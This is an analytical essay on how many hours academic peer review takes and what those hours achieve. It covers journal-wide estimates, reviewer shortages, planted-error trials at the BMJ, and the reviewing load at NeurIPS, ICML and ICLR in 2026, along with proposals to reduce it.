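LeBlanc and colleagues distinguish the earnings that reviewers forgo, or that publishers save, from the price journals would pay if they started paying for reviews. Wages are a reasonable measure of the earnings. For the price, they argue that only the time should count, because a reviewer with a higher salary doesn't necessarily write a better report. At the wages in the table above, the same six-hour review costs $416 in the United States and $200 in China. A journal paying for reviews would have little reason to accept that difference if the reports were equally good.

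The amount journals would have to pay depends on how many people would review at a given fee, which is hard to infer from salaries. Some reviewers already work for free, and others decline because no plausible fee would make up for the lost time. LeBlanc and colleagues estimate a first review at $179, but they cite a study in finance, where journals commonly pay less than a third of that, $50 per review, however long it takes.

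The wage-cost of peer review also changes with academic pay, even if reviewers do the same work. If pay goes up by 20%, so does the wage-cost. Aczel and colleagues compare this to live classical music, which becomes more expensive relative to other things because wages rise while a performance takes as many hours of labour as ever. Hours are therefore a better basis for comparing one year with another, or for estimating the cost of a new kind of review.

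## Earlier totals and who does the reviewing

At least three groups estimated the total amount of journal reviewing before the estimate of 130 million hours for 2020. A British study in 2008 valued the unpaid time at £1.9 billion a year. Later studies estimated 63.4 million hours for biomedicine alone in 2015 and 68.5 million hours for all fields in 2016. The last two estimates are hard to reconcile because biomedicine produces less than half of the world's papers.

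### How the three totals were built

The Research Information Network, a British body, commissioned the 2008 study from Cambridge Economic Policy Associates. Corbyn (2008), in *Unpaid peer review is worth £1.9bn*, reported that the study estimated the worldwide cost of everything from doing the research to reading the articles at £175 billion a year. Unpaid reviewing accounted for £1.9 billion of that, or about 1%, and reading for £34 billion. In a letter to Times Higher Education, the network called the £1.9 billion a "non-cash contribution" and denied proposing that journals pay reviewers.

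The total cost appears to rise in proportion to the number of articles. Neylon writes in *What is the cost of peer review?* that the study modelled ten years of 2.5% growth in research, which produced 28% more articles and added £531 million to the cost of review, or 28% of £1.9 billion. The study probably also used national pay rates, since British researchers reviewed 7.1% of articles but accounted for 8.7% of the cost. The £1.9 billion total is given without the number of hours, which depends on the wage. It would pay for 63 million hours at £30 an hour, but only 38 million at £50.

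Publons' total uses the formula that Aczel and colleagues later borrowed, so the two estimates aren't independent. Publons estimated that 2.9 million articles in Web of Science, an index of selected journals, required 13.7 million reviews. At five hours each, these reviews would take 68.5 million hours, which Culley (2018), Publons' head of marketing, gave in *Survey* as the annual requirement. Aczel and colleagues' total for 2020 is nearly twice as high because they used a database with more articles and assumed six hours per review. Publons' total leaves out journals that Web of Science doesn't index, and multiplying by a median review time probably makes the total too low.

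The formula allows about 2.5 reviews for each submission that reaches reviewers, which is close to the 2.7 in ScholarOne records elsewhere in Publons' report. The comparison doesn't test the assumed acceptance rate.

The biomedical total comes from *The Global Burden of Journal Peer Review in the Biomedical Literature* (Kovanis, Porcher and colleagues, 2016). They started with the 1.1 million articles added in 2015 to MEDLINE, an index of biomedical journals, and allowed for manuscripts that never get published. They used the 2009 Sense About Science survey to estimate how often authors resubmit a paper. They then assumed that editors desk-reject 25% of submissions, send the rest to an average of 2.5 reviewers, and put 90% of those manuscripts through a second round of review.

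The result was 9.0 million reviews, or about 8 per published article, compared with 4.6 in Publons' formula. Much of the gap comes from second rounds of review. Kovanis and colleagues also drew the time spent on every review from the 2009 survey, which gave an average of about seven hours. They did not allow for re-reviews being shorter, so their estimate of the hours spent is probably too high.

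Their published formula also seems to overcount resubmissions. In its worked example, 1,000 manuscripts produce 5,450 submissions, although authors submit each one at most three times. The correct number is 2,800. If the main calculation has the same error, the true numbers of reviews and hours are lower, by an amount that depends on how often authors resubmit.

The 63.4 million hours cover only biomedicine, which Kovanis and colleagues estimate makes up 44% of scientific publications. If other fields required as much reviewing per paper, the worldwide total would be 144 million hours, more than twice Publons' figure for the following year. None of the three totals covers grant proposals.

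### Enough reviewers on paper

Kovanis and colleagues wanted to know whether science has enough reviewers, so they compared the number needed with the number available. Reviewers on Publons in 2015 averaged about five reviews each, so 9.0 million reviews would take 1.8 million people. For the number available, they counted the authors of biomedical papers under four definitions:

| Who could review | Surplus over the number needed |
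|---|---|
| Anyone who co-authored a paper that year | 249% |
| First or last authors in the past three years | 234% |
| First, second or last authors that year | 64% |
| First or last authors that year | 15% |

The first definition gives 6.4 million potential reviewers and the last gives 2.1 million. If resubmissions were overcounted, the real surplus would be larger than estimated, because overcounting raises only the estimated number of reviewers needed.

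Many people in the surplus, though, may be unwilling or unqualified to review the papers that need reviewers. The model treats biomedicine as one pool, but a cardiologist is poorly qualified to review a paper on plant genetics. It also assumes that the extra authors would do as many reviews as people who already review. When Kovanis and colleagues used reviewing records from a single journal, *Nature Materials*, the strictest definition produced a large shortage. This overstates the shortage, because most researchers review for more than one journal.

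### The busiest reviewers

In the same model, 20% of researchers do 69% to 94% of the reviews. The range is wide because each definition includes a different number of authors who review nothing. Counting every co-author includes the most of them, which makes the work look most unequal.

Among people who do review, the busiest 5% gave 18.9 million hours, or 30% of the total. These people, about 90,000 of them, averaged 210 hours a year, which is more than five weeks of full-time work. Other reviewers averaged 26 hours. In Publons' records, about 10% of reviewers did half of the reviews. The two results aren't independent, because Kovanis and colleagues took their distribution of reviews from Publons, where people mostly report their own reviews.

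Petchey, Fox and Haddon (2014), in *Imbalance in Individual Researcher's Peer Review Activities*, used journal records instead. They compared the number of reviews that researchers wrote for four British ecology journals between 2003 and 2010 with the number that their own submissions required. Depending on the assumptions, 12% to 44% of researchers wrote more than twice as many reviews as their submissions required, and 20% to 52% wrote fewer than half as many. Some who wrote too few reviews for these journals may have made up the difference at others.

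A heavy reviewing load isn't necessarily unfair, since a researcher who submits many papers should review more. But Moreno describes a small group of visible and reliable people who are repeatedly invited to review, which would give them more work however many papers they submit.

### Reviews per person per year

| Source | People counted | Reviews a year |
|---|---|---|
| Kovanis and colleagues | All potential biomedical reviewers, including those who do none | 1.4–4.2 |
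| Aczel and colleagues, from Publons' staff | The average reviewer | 4.73 |
| LeBlanc and colleagues | Survey respondents, mostly recruited online | Medians of 6 first reviews and 3 re-reviews |
| Puehringer and colleagues | Social scientists in Austria | 7.55 |
| Bogner and Verdecchia | Active reviewers in empirical software engineering | 25–32 |

The highest figure comes from Bogner and Verdecchia's (2026) survey of 120 people, *The State of Peer Review in Empirical Software Engineering*. About two-thirds of the reviews were for conferences, which leaves perhaps 8 to 11 a year for journals and workshops. The survey excluded re-reviews, which would add to the total.

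Bogner and Verdecchia surveyed people who had reviewed at least one paper in the past year, recruiting some of them by emailing the programme committees of three conferences. Two-thirds of the respondents held tenured posts. Thirty-six had done at least 25 conference reviews, whereas *Towards A Sustainable Future for Peer Review in Software Engineering* (2026) mentions that "some members" of the field do more than 20 a year.

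Another result from the survey also suggests that its respondents review more than most authors. A rule of thumb in the field is to review three papers for each one submitted, and 78 of the 120 respondents said they had exceeded it. If papers get about three reviews each and have several authors, most authors can't be reviewing that much. The respondents may have overstated their contributions, or other authors may be reviewing much less.

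Surveys of active reviewers give high figures partly because they leave out people who did no reviews, and partly because busy reviewers are easier to find. Suppose nine people do 2 reviews a year each and a tenth person does 32, for an average of 5. A survey that contacts the writers of randomly chosen reviews will reach the tenth person 64% of the time, and the average answer will be about 21. Recruiting through programme committees probably has a milder version of this effect.

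A worldwide estimate must calculate the number of reviews from the number of papers, as in the formulas above. Multiplying 25 reviews by the number of researchers would give a total that is far too high. The survey figures are more useful for showing how much work is already done by the people editors rely on.

### 4.5 invitations for one review

Reviewers have become harder to recruit, according to ScholarOne's records. Silverchair, which owns ScholarOne, reports that the system's pool of reviewers grew by 54% between 2018 and 2025. Yet editors now send 4.5 invitations for each review, nearly double the 2.3 that Saver gives for 2018 in *Future of peer review*. Publons had forecast 3.6 for 2025, so recruiting has worsened faster than the earlier trend suggested.

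These numbers follow from the share of invitations that people accept. NISO's *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026) puts that share at 43% for 2018 and 22% for 2024, or 2.3 and 4.5 invitations per acceptance. The number per finished review is somewhat higher, since some people accept and never submit a review.

Accounts of the data differ on the end year. NISO dates the 22% figure to 2024, while Saver describes a fall of nearly half between 2018 and 2025. Silverchair says it used eight years of data, which fits 2018 to 2025, but its previous annual report charted acceptance rates only up to 2024. The new series seems slightly more likely to end in 2025, though a summary may have mixed the two series. The choice of end year hardly affects the size of the decline.

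NISO also reports that invitations rose by more than 100%. If they doubled while acceptance fell from 43% to 22%, the number of accepted invitations barely changed. Because the pool was 54% larger, the average member would be accepting about a third fewer reviews than in 2018. Even if invitations had risen by 150%, the average would have fallen by 17%. These estimates are rough because the pool may include many people who seldom review, but they suggest that the typical reviewer is refusing more requests without doing more work.

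Silverchair sells ScholarOne to publishers and has a commercial interest in how they respond to these numbers. In October 2026 it began offering ScholarOne clients a tool for finding reviewers (Hansen, 2026, *Prophy Brings Explainable Reviewer Matching to ScholarOne Manuscripts*). A month later, two journals published figures from their own records, covering 16,905 invitations, that also show a steep decline (Morley, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026, *Decreasing Reviewer Engagement Trends at Two STFM Journals*). At *Family Medicine*, the share of invitations accepted fell from 71% in 2010 to 42% in 2025. At the smaller *PRiMER*, it fell from 74% in 2016 to 43%.

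Agreement was lower still in the first months of 2026, at 38% and 20%, but those figures cover only part of a year. Across the two journals, the share of reviews completed also fell, from 90% in 2010 to 82% in 2025. Morley and colleagues cite a similar decline at *Biological Invasions*, from about 60% agreement in 2003 to just under 40% in 2023. Recruiting reviewers is harder at some journals than at others, but it has become harder at all three.

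### Too few reviewers or too few invited

Many editors and authors see a shortage of reviewers. *Will anyone review this paper?* (2025) describes the supply as "stretched thin", and The Scholarly Kitchen's *Do we need revolution in peer review* (2026) blames the growing number of manuscripts and researchers' other work. Submissions to ScholarOne journals reached 3.86 million in 2025, up 7% in a year, according to *The Pressure Point* (Hansen, 2026). In the software engineering survey, 110 of 120 respondents named high workload as an obstacle to better reviews. At the two family medicine journals, a falling share of the reviewers who had agreed to review completed the work, which also suggests that people are short of time.

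Others argue that editors keep asking the same people. Silverchair calls this "a targeting problem" and reports that editors rely most on the least effective ways of finding reviewers. Silverchair has an interest in selling a search tool, so its findings call for caution, but the method it found most effective was an existing relationship rather than a tool. Reviewers told Publons in 2018 that they usually declined because the paper was outside their expertise or they were too busy. Better matching could reduce refusals due to lack of expertise.

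The strongest evidence that invitations are uneven is geographical. In Publons' data for 2013–17, researchers in emerging economies wrote 0.66 reviews per paper they submitted, compared with 1.95 in established ones, yet they were more likely to accept when invited. Established regions had 96% of the editors. Editors and reviewers came from the same region in 38% of reviews, compared with the 14% expected if editors ignored region. In NISO's summary of the 2026 data, reviewers in East and Southeast Asia still accept more often than those in the United States and Western Europe.

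Editors have already begun to recruit reviewers from more regions. Silverchair's 2025 report shows that since 2018, reviews from South Asia have risen by 93% and those from Southeast Asia by 80%, while those from North America have fallen by 5.7%. Reviewers accepted a smaller share of invitations over the same period, so wider recruitment hasn't been enough to stop the decline so far. New reviewers may also become less willing to review once they get as many invitations as everyone else.

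Both explanations are probably partly right. Editors are running short of willing reviewers where they usually look, while many published researchers elsewhere get few invitations. There is good evidence of unused reviewing capacity, but no one has shown how many of these researchers could competently review the papers that are waiting.

The surplus that Kovanis and colleagues found could also shrink. Their estimate of supply grows only when more people publish, so it keeps up with demand if new authors write the additional papers, but not if the same authors each write more. Under their strictest definition, a 15% rise in papers per author would eliminate the surplus, unless editors rejected more papers without sending them for review.

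## Whether longer reviews find more errors

The time reviewers spend is a good guide to the time a paper needs only if more time makes a review better. The evidence for this is weak. At the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, review quality rose with time spent, up to about three hours, and then levelled off. In experiments there, reviewers missed about two-thirds of the major errors researchers had inserted in papers, and brief training helped them find more without spending noticeably longer.

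### The three-hour plateau

The evidence that review quality plateaus as reviewers spend more time comes from a 1998 *JAMA* study by Black and colleagues of reviews of 420 *BMJ* manuscripts. Reviewers reported how long they had spent, and four editors rated the reviews on a seven-item scale with an overall score. *Being critical and constructive*, a reviewing guide for librarians, says the study found no further improvement after three hours.

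Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, say the same study found that self-reported time did not predict quality in a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a good review. The two accounts can both be right if the rise over the first three hours was small, or if it disappeared once the analysis allowed for who was reviewing. Reviewers who were under 40 or had training in epidemiology or statistics wrote better reviews, but these characteristics explained only 2% of the variation in quality.

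In an early analysis of what appears to be the same trial, printed in Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts* (1997), the average review scored 20 on a scale from 7 to 35, so the scale's upper limit probably doesn't explain why quality leveled off.

The librarians' guide also cites a study in which reviews that took four hours or more were better, so three hours is not a firm threshold. If the plateau is real, the typical reviewer in the surveys, who spends 3 to 6 hours, has already reached it.

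Later research has added little on this point. Callaham and Tercier analyzed 2,856 reviews for an emergency medicine journal but did not record how long each one took. Kulstad's letter in response, *Training and Experience of Peer Reviewers* (2007), proposed testing time as a predictor, although the *BMJ* study had already done so. Barnett and colleagues asked reviewers how long they had spent and how certain they were of their recommendation. Time spent did not help to predict certainty, though reviewers who are certain can still be wrong.

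### What the correlation can hide

Reviewers decide how long to spend, and their reasons may also affect the quality of the review. Suppose that every extra hour helps any reviewer find half an error more. A specialist who knows the methods finds three errors in two hours, while a newcomer to the topic needs four hours to find three. These data would show no relationship between hours and errors, even though each reviewer would have found a fourth error with two more hours. A plateau could arise in the same way if many reviews longer than three hours came from people struggling with the paper.

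A correlation can also make review time look more useful than it is. Conscientious reviewers may spend longer and write better reports without the extra hours being the reason. Finding an error also adds time, because the reviewer has to confirm and explain it. Mistakes in recalling hours, however, tend to make any real relationship look weaker.

Editors' ratings are another limitation. The *BMJ* scale covers how well a reviewer discusses a paper's methods and whether the comments are constructive and backed by evidence. An editor can judge most of that from the review, but can't easily tell which errors the reviewer missed.

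A direct test would give many reviewers the same flawed paper and randomly assign some two hours and others six. The *BMJ* trials instead measured review time as an outcome. A study described in *A multi-disciplinary perspective on emergent and future innovations in peer review* comes a little closer, because signed reviews took longer and were better than unsigned ones. But people who sign a review may take more care over every sentence, so the extra time may not explain the improvement.

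### Errors planted at the *BMJ*

Researchers can measure what reviewers miss by planting errors in a paper. Godlee, Gale and Martyn, whose abstract is also in the Peer Review Congress collection, took a paper that a medical journal had accepted and, with its authors' permission, added eight weaknesses. They sent it to 420 potential reviewers and received 221 reports. The median reviewer commented on two of the weaknesses, and nobody commented on more than five.

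The researchers also varied whether reviewers knew the authors' names and whether they had to sign their reports. Neither significantly changed the number of weaknesses found, so the benefit of signing in the other study may not extend to catching errors. One group received the paper as an ordinary review request and did not know about the experiment. Its results were not significantly different either, which makes it less likely that the others did badly because they knew it was a test.

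*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) reports a later, larger trial. The researchers prepared three papers about randomized trials, each with nine major and five minor errors, and about 600 *BMJ* reviewers agreed to take part. After reviewing the first paper, one group attended a full-day workshop, another received materials to study at home, and a third had no training. Reviewers received the second paper two to three months after the training and the third about six months later.

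In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that each paper had between 418 and 522 reviewers, so these averages are precise for the people who took part.

Training made a modest difference:

| Group | Major errors found in second paper | Major errors found in third paper |
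|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 |
| Home study | 3.14 | 3.37 |

On the second paper, trained reviewers found 39% to 47% more major errors than untrained ones. On the third, the differences were smaller and no longer statistically significant after adjustment for the reviewers' results on the first paper. Some of the apparent improvement over the three papers arose because weaker reviewers were more likely to leave the trial. Those who reviewed only the first paper had found 2.11 major errors in it, compared with 2.67 for those who continued.

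In the trial, trained reviewers took a mean of 117 minutes and untrained ones 109, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a meta-analysis. The difference was not significant. The trained reviewers found more errors mainly because they knew better what to look for, since eight extra minutes are unlikely to explain it. All three groups spent less time on the third paper than on the first two, yet found slightly more errors in it. The papers differed, though, so this doesn't show that reviewers can spend less time without missing more errors.

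Two hours is less than the median in any of the surveys. Reviewers knew that the papers were part of a study and may have made less effort, but some realized that the papers contained deliberate errors and searched harder.

Schroter and colleagues also suggest that some reviewers stopped looking once they had found enough errors to reject a paper. A reviewer who notices that patients were not fairly assigned to treatments has little reason to list eight more faults, so the count of errors understates what these reviewers could have found. But between 30% and 42% of reviewers, depending on whether they stayed in the trial, did not recommend rejecting the first paper. Having already found enough to reject a paper can't explain why reviewers who did not reject the papers found fewer errors, or why fewer than 40% of them noticed the biased assignment.

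### Longer training and longer reports

Later trials of training have found much the same. Cochrane, an organization that summarizes medical evidence, reviewed ten studies of training for journal and grant reviewers and concluded that training may slightly improve their ability to detect errors. Emails reminding reviewers to use reporting checklists probably made little or no difference to how completely authors reported their work.

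A much longer course had a clearer effect on ratings. In *Effectiveness of the researcher-led “Peerspectives” peer review training course*, Rohmann, Wülk and colleagues (2026) followed doctoral students through about 18 weeks of training, with 12 hours of lectures and 12 hours of workshops. The students reviewed real *BMJ* submissions before and after the course, and two editors scored each report without knowing when the student had written it. The average score rose from 3.47 to 3.83 out of 5, and the median report length rose from 666 to 784 words.

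The longer reports were also better, but the course could have caused both the added length and the higher quality. The study had no control group and did not count hours or errors. The average score rose by 0.36, just short of the 0.4 that the *BMJ* researchers had earlier set as large enough to matter to editors, though the median rose by 0.5. Even after the course, 6% of the students' reports received the top score, compared with 30% of the reports that the journal's own reviewers wrote on the same manuscripts.

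### Too little time

Many errors that survive review are visible in the paper itself. *The present and future of peer review* cites research in which 18% of statistical results in psychology journals were reported incorrectly. A reviewer can often find such errors by recalculating a result from the other numbers in the same sentence. Few reviewers seem to do this, which suggests that many would catch more errors if they set aside time for it.

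Machine-learning papers show a similar pattern. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI checker that flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper in 2,500 papers published at two conferences and in a journal. Depending on the venue, 24% to 36% of the papers had at least one potentially substantive mistake. Some of the flags may be wrong, but the original reviewers had the same papers the checker worked from.

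In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and counted how many 11 AI systems or settings found. The best found 71, and together they found 93. The systems had only the altered text, so a reviewer did not need the authors' data to find most of these errors. Litvak did not measure false alarms and tested no human reviewers, so the results can't show how many hours a person would need.

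### Too little knowledge or access

Other errors are not visible in the manuscript. *Pandora's Box* (2024) describes an influential 2010 economics paper whose errors were discovered three years later, when a doctoral student tried to replicate it and the authors supplied their data. A reviewer could probably have spent a week reading the paper without finding them.

Even people who ask for a paper's data often have trouble getting it. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study in which researchers asked authors for the data and code behind 204 papers in *Science* and could reproduce the results of only 26%. A reviewer with unlimited time and the same materials would presumably have failed to reproduce most of the others too.

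Omissions are also hard to notice. All seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were deletions, such as the removal of a statement that the authors had reported all their measures. Finding an omission requires knowing what should be there. The *BMJ* reviewers did worst on errors about a study's context, and finding those may also require knowing the subject.

The usual signs of expertise don't identify good reviewers, which weakens the case that expertise limits what reviewers find. In Callaham and Tercier's data, neither academic rank nor formal training in critical appraisal predicted better reviews, and the full statistical model did barely better than chance. But the journal had already stopped using its worst reviewers, which makes differences harder to detect, and the survey didn't measure how well reviewers knew each paper's topic. *The present and future of peer review*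 notes that it is hard to recruit people who can assess every part of a manuscript. A biologist who can't follow a statistical model may gain little from reading it for another hour.

### Where extra hours might help

Researchers can easily vary an AI reviewer's effort while holding everything else constant. Litvak ran several models with and without a setting for longer reasoning, and reported both results for two of them. One caught 71 errors with extra reasoning and 66 without, while the other caught 56 with it and 60 without. Litvak warns against drawing conclusions from gaps this small. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, but combining the general-purpose models raised the total to 91. The models date from the first half of 2026, and people may respond differently to extra time.

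A second human reviewer may also add more than a longer review by the first. If each of the nine major errors in the *BMJ* papers had a 29% chance of being caught and reviewers worked independently, two reviewers would together find 50% of the errors and three would find 64%. The true figures are probably lower, because some errors are harder to catch than others, so reviewers tend to miss the same ones. No comparable estimate exists for one reviewer working two or three times as long, so adding reviewers may not be the better use of the hours.

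Three hours seems about enough for the kind of report editors usually receive, but that figure is weak evidence of how long it takes to verify a paper. Verification may require separate tasks, like those that took Ngiam about 10 hours per review.

One such task is comparing a paper with its preregistration. In the *Discrepancy review* trial, an additional reviewer did only this for 21 manuscripts. All five editors who answered a questionnaire said they would use the method again, and two said arranging it took them 6 and 30 minutes. A reviewer who spends an hour on a check like this examines something that a general reader of the manuscript may never look at.

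## Machine-learning conferences in 2026

Reviewers for three of the largest machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, wrote about 308,000 reviews in 2026. At an assumed two to three hours each, the reviews took about 620,000 to 920,000 hours, or 310 to 460 working years. The few surveys of conference reviewers fit three hours better than two. Conferences have responded to the load in several ways, but no one has yet measured a substantial saving in reviewers' hours.

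*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) notes that computer science conferences publish full papers and often have as much prestige as journals. These conferences also send a much larger share of papers to reviewers than journals do. Journals may desk-reject almost half of what they receive. By 6 November 2026, ICLR 2027 had desk-rejected 1,682 papers, while 40,458 had received ratings.

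### 308,000 reviews

NeurIPS received 9,122 submissions in 2021, 21,575 in 2025 (NeurIPS, *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs*, 2025) and 30,709 in 2026. ICML grew from 6,538 submissions in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. At ICLR, the number of papers with ratings more than doubled in one year, from 18,791 to 40,458. Growth at the 2023–25 rate would have brought it to only about 26,400. Many people attribute the jump to AI writing tools, but the ratings data can't be used to test that explanation.

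| Conference | Papers | Reviews | Hours at 2 per review | Hours at 3 per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2026, main track | 23,918 | 90,822 | 182,000 | 272,000 |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 30,709 | about 92,000 | 184,000 | 276,000 |
| ICLR 2027, by 6 November | 40,458 | 125,048 | 250,000 | 375,000 |

The review counts for ICML and ICLR come from records, but Arbuzov and colleagues assumed three reviews per paper for NeurIPS. At their two hours per review, the NeurIPS reviews come to 92 working years. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* gives 188 working years for ICLR, about twice as many, because ICLR had about 36% more reviews and the paper assumes three hours per review instead of two.

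NeurIPS accepted 7,900 papers, so reviewers spent 23 hours per accepted paper if each review took two hours, or 35 hours if each took three. The journal formula gave 28 hours per published article, so NeurIPS and journals seem to use similar amounts of reviewers' time for each paper they publish.

These totals exclude the area chairs, who oversee the reviewers and recommend decisions. ICML 2026 had 1,728 of them, or one for every 14 papers. If they spent an hour on each paper (an invented figure), they would add about 25,000 hours.

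### Two hours, three hours or more

The best evidence for three hours per review is a 2021 survey by ISMIR, a conference on music information retrieval. The organizers invited 95 experienced reviewers, and 46 responded. Their average was 3 hours, with answers ranging from 30 minutes to 8 hours. The organizers counted "half a day" as six hours, which may have raised the average slightly. But everyone invited had overseen other reviewers or was about to, and experienced reviewers tend to be faster, which may have lowered it.

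Most respondents thought the time they spent was about right, though some wanted to spend an hour or two less. One had heard that a review should take one to two hours but couldn't "go faster than 2-3 hours".

An older survey by ICML (2012) asked about the whole process instead of a single review. The average across 161 answers was 28 hours. The published results don't give the number of papers per reviewer, so the time per paper is uncertain:

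| Papers per reviewer | Hours per paper |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5.6 |
| 7 | 4.0 |
| 9 | 3.1 |

In 2026, ICML's main-track reviewers averaged 5.2 reviews each. If the load was similar in 2012, reviewers spent more than five hours on each paper. But 13% of the reviewers who took the survey were also area chairs, and some may have included that work in their answers.

The 28 hours also include work done after writing the first review. Nearly all respondents read the authors' replies and discussed papers with other reviewers, and 63% changed at least one review as a result of discussion. The estimates for NeurIPS and ICLR include no separate time for this work. If each review took five hours in total, reviewing for the three conferences would have taken about 1.5 million hours in 2026.

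More recent surveys cover workload and AI use rather than hours per review. Reviewers may well spend less time on each paper now than in 2012. Gan (2026) found in *Execution and Evaluation* that ICLR reviews have become shorter since 2022, although length is a poor measure of time spent. Three hours is a reasonable estimate for a first review, and two is probably a little low.

Neither figure shows that reviewers check papers thoroughly. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which researchers inserted a flaw and only one of 79 human reviews identified it.

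### How much reviewers disagree

Arbuzov and colleagues treat a rating as the paper's quality plus a random error. By quality they mean whatever different reviewers' judgements of a paper have in common, which could include a shared mistake. Review noise is the variance of the error divided by the variance of quality across papers. If the noise is *v*, two reviews of the same paper have this correlation:

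correlation = 1 ÷ (1 + *v*)

For ICLR 2027 the estimated noise is 4.21, so the correlation between two reviewers is 1 ÷ 5.21, or 0.19. A correlation of 1 would mean the two reviewers always ranked papers identically, and 0 would mean their ratings were unrelated. Averaging three reviews divides the noise by three, so the averages from two separate groups of three reviewers would correlate at 0.42. The entered ratings correlate slightly less, at 0.16 for two reviews, because reviewers can't express small differences on a four-level scale.

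In 2023 the estimated correlation was 0.27. It fell between 2023 and 2025, when the rating scale stayed the same, because papers' average ratings moved closer together as the share of ratings that signalled a clear accept dropped from 12.0% to 7.8%. The papers may have become more similar in quality, or reviewers may have become more reluctant to give high ratings. The ratings don't support overwork as an explanation, since reviewers of the same paper disagreed slightly less in 2025 than in 2023.

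Gan reports that ICLR reviewers have also become less confident. But their stated confidence hardly changed between 2023 and 2025, so most of the decline probably came before or after that period.

NeurIPS has twice tested how much disagreement affects decisions. In 2014 and 2021, its organizers sent about 10% of submissions to two independent committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) compare the results in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*

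| | 2014 | 2021 | If the 2021 decisions were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers in the comparison | 166 | 882 | – |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% | 35.1% |
| Papers accepted by one committee that the other rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| Papers rejected by one committee that the other accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% | 22.7% |

A new committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers, though acceptance was far from random. The two committees agreed more often on which papers to reject. They agreed least about the very best papers. One committee chose 29 for special presentations and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

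Some of these disagreements were over decisions that area chairs had marked as close calls. Counting those cases as agreement lowers the disagreement rate from 23% to 16%.

The committees' average scores correlated at 0.575 before the authors' replies and the discussion, and at 0.586 afterwards, so this stage made the scores hardly more consistent between committees. The hours that reviewers spend on it may still help authors improve their papers.

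### What 50 more working years would buy

ICLR 2027 papers had an average of 3.09 reviews by 6 November, compared with 3.9 the year before. Matching the 2026 average would take about 33,000 more reviews, or 50 working years at three hours per review.

*An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* simulates what those reviews would achieve. The simulated conference accepts the 32% of papers with the highest average ratings. Of the accepted papers, 58.5% are also in the top 32% by quality, and the extra reviews raise this share to 60.8%.

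That is about 300 more deserving papers among nearly 13,000 acceptances, with roughly 330 hours of reviewing for each of the 300. If each review took two hours, the total would be 33 working years, or 220 hours for each of those papers.

A finer rating scale would be far cheaper. ICLR went from six rating levels to four for 2027. In the simulation, going back to six raises the share of deserving papers by 1.6 points without any extra reviews. Both results apply to a conference that decides on first-round averages alone. ICLR's area chairs also consider the authors' replies and the discussion, so the real gains could be larger or smaller.

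### Caps and compulsory reviewing

Conferences have begun to limit how many papers each author can submit. For 2027, ICLR allows at most 20, and CVPR, a computer-vision conference, allows 25. Fewer than 0.2% of ICLR authors had submitted more than 20 papers in the previous cycle, so ICLR's cap will save hardly any reviewing time at first. It could matter more later if AI tools let more authors write dozens of papers a year.

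ICLR also allows authors who have never published at a major venue to submit only one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. In simulations by Arbuzov and colleagues, this rule blocks 3.6% of papers and saves about 4% of peer-review hours, or 15,000 hours for a conference that uses 375,000. Authors new to the conference lead 76% of the blocked papers, though they make up 29% of all authors in the simulation. The blocked papers are about as good as the rest.

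A much stricter limit of two papers per lead author would save 24% of the review hours. But about 6% of the papers in the top 3% would never be reviewed, even if authors were fairly good at choosing which of their papers to submit.

ICLR and NeurIPS also require many authors to review in return for submitting, which spreads the work over more people without reducing the total. ICML 2026 had a similar rule. Its average main-track load was 5.2 reviews per reviewer, which would take 10 to 16 hours at two to three hours per review. Without compulsory reviewers, the volunteers would have had to do more.

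The main objection to rules that require authors to review is that authors aren't always qualified to review the papers that need reviewing. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) argues that such rules may increase the supply of reviewers but can't create scarce expertise on demand. About a fifth of ICLR's 2026 submissions had no author who qualified as a reviewer. In Bogner and Verdecchia's survey, 64 of 120 software engineering reviewers said that papers outside their expertise often kept them from writing better reviews.

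People who have to review may also do the minimum. ICML banned some reviewers from using AI and caught 398 compulsory reviewers breaking the ban, then rejected 497 of those reviewers' own submissions as a penalty. But compulsory reviewing lets a conference punish careless work, because it can reject the reviewers' own papers.

### Sorting summaries at six minutes each

Arbuzov and colleagues propose saving hours by giving full reviews only to papers with a good chance of acceptance. An AI system first rejects the 20% of papers it rates as worst written or least sound. It also drafts a short summary of each paper, which the authors correct. One author from each submission ranks summaries in sets of ten, at an assumed six minutes per summary. Twenty of these authors rank each paper that passes the AI check. The top 30% of all submissions then get three full reviews each.

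The expected time per submission is:

ranking: 0.8 × 20 readers × 0.1 hours = 1.6 hours

full reviews: 0.3 × 3 reviews × 2 hours = 1.8 hours

The total is 3.4 hours per paper, compared with 6 hours if every paper gets three full reviews. For NeurIPS 2026, this would reduce the total from 184,000 hours to about 104,000. If a full review takes three hours rather than two, the total per paper is 4.3 hours, compared with 9, and ICLR 2027 would need about 87 working years instead of 188.

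The calculation leaves out the half hour that authors would spend correcting each summary. Including it raises the time from 3.4 to 3.9 hours and lowers the saving from 43% to 35%. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that readers spend six minutes on each summary. If they spent 16, the process would take as long as the current one.

In the simulation, the process also selects better papers, because averaging 20 quick judgements removes more noise than averaging three slow ones. It accepts 95.5% of papers ranked between the top 3% and the top 10%, compared with 74% under the current system. This assumes that someone ranking summaries judges each paper as accurately as a reviewer who reads it in full, which no one has tested. With three times as much noise in the rankings, the process still accepts 85.8% of these papers.

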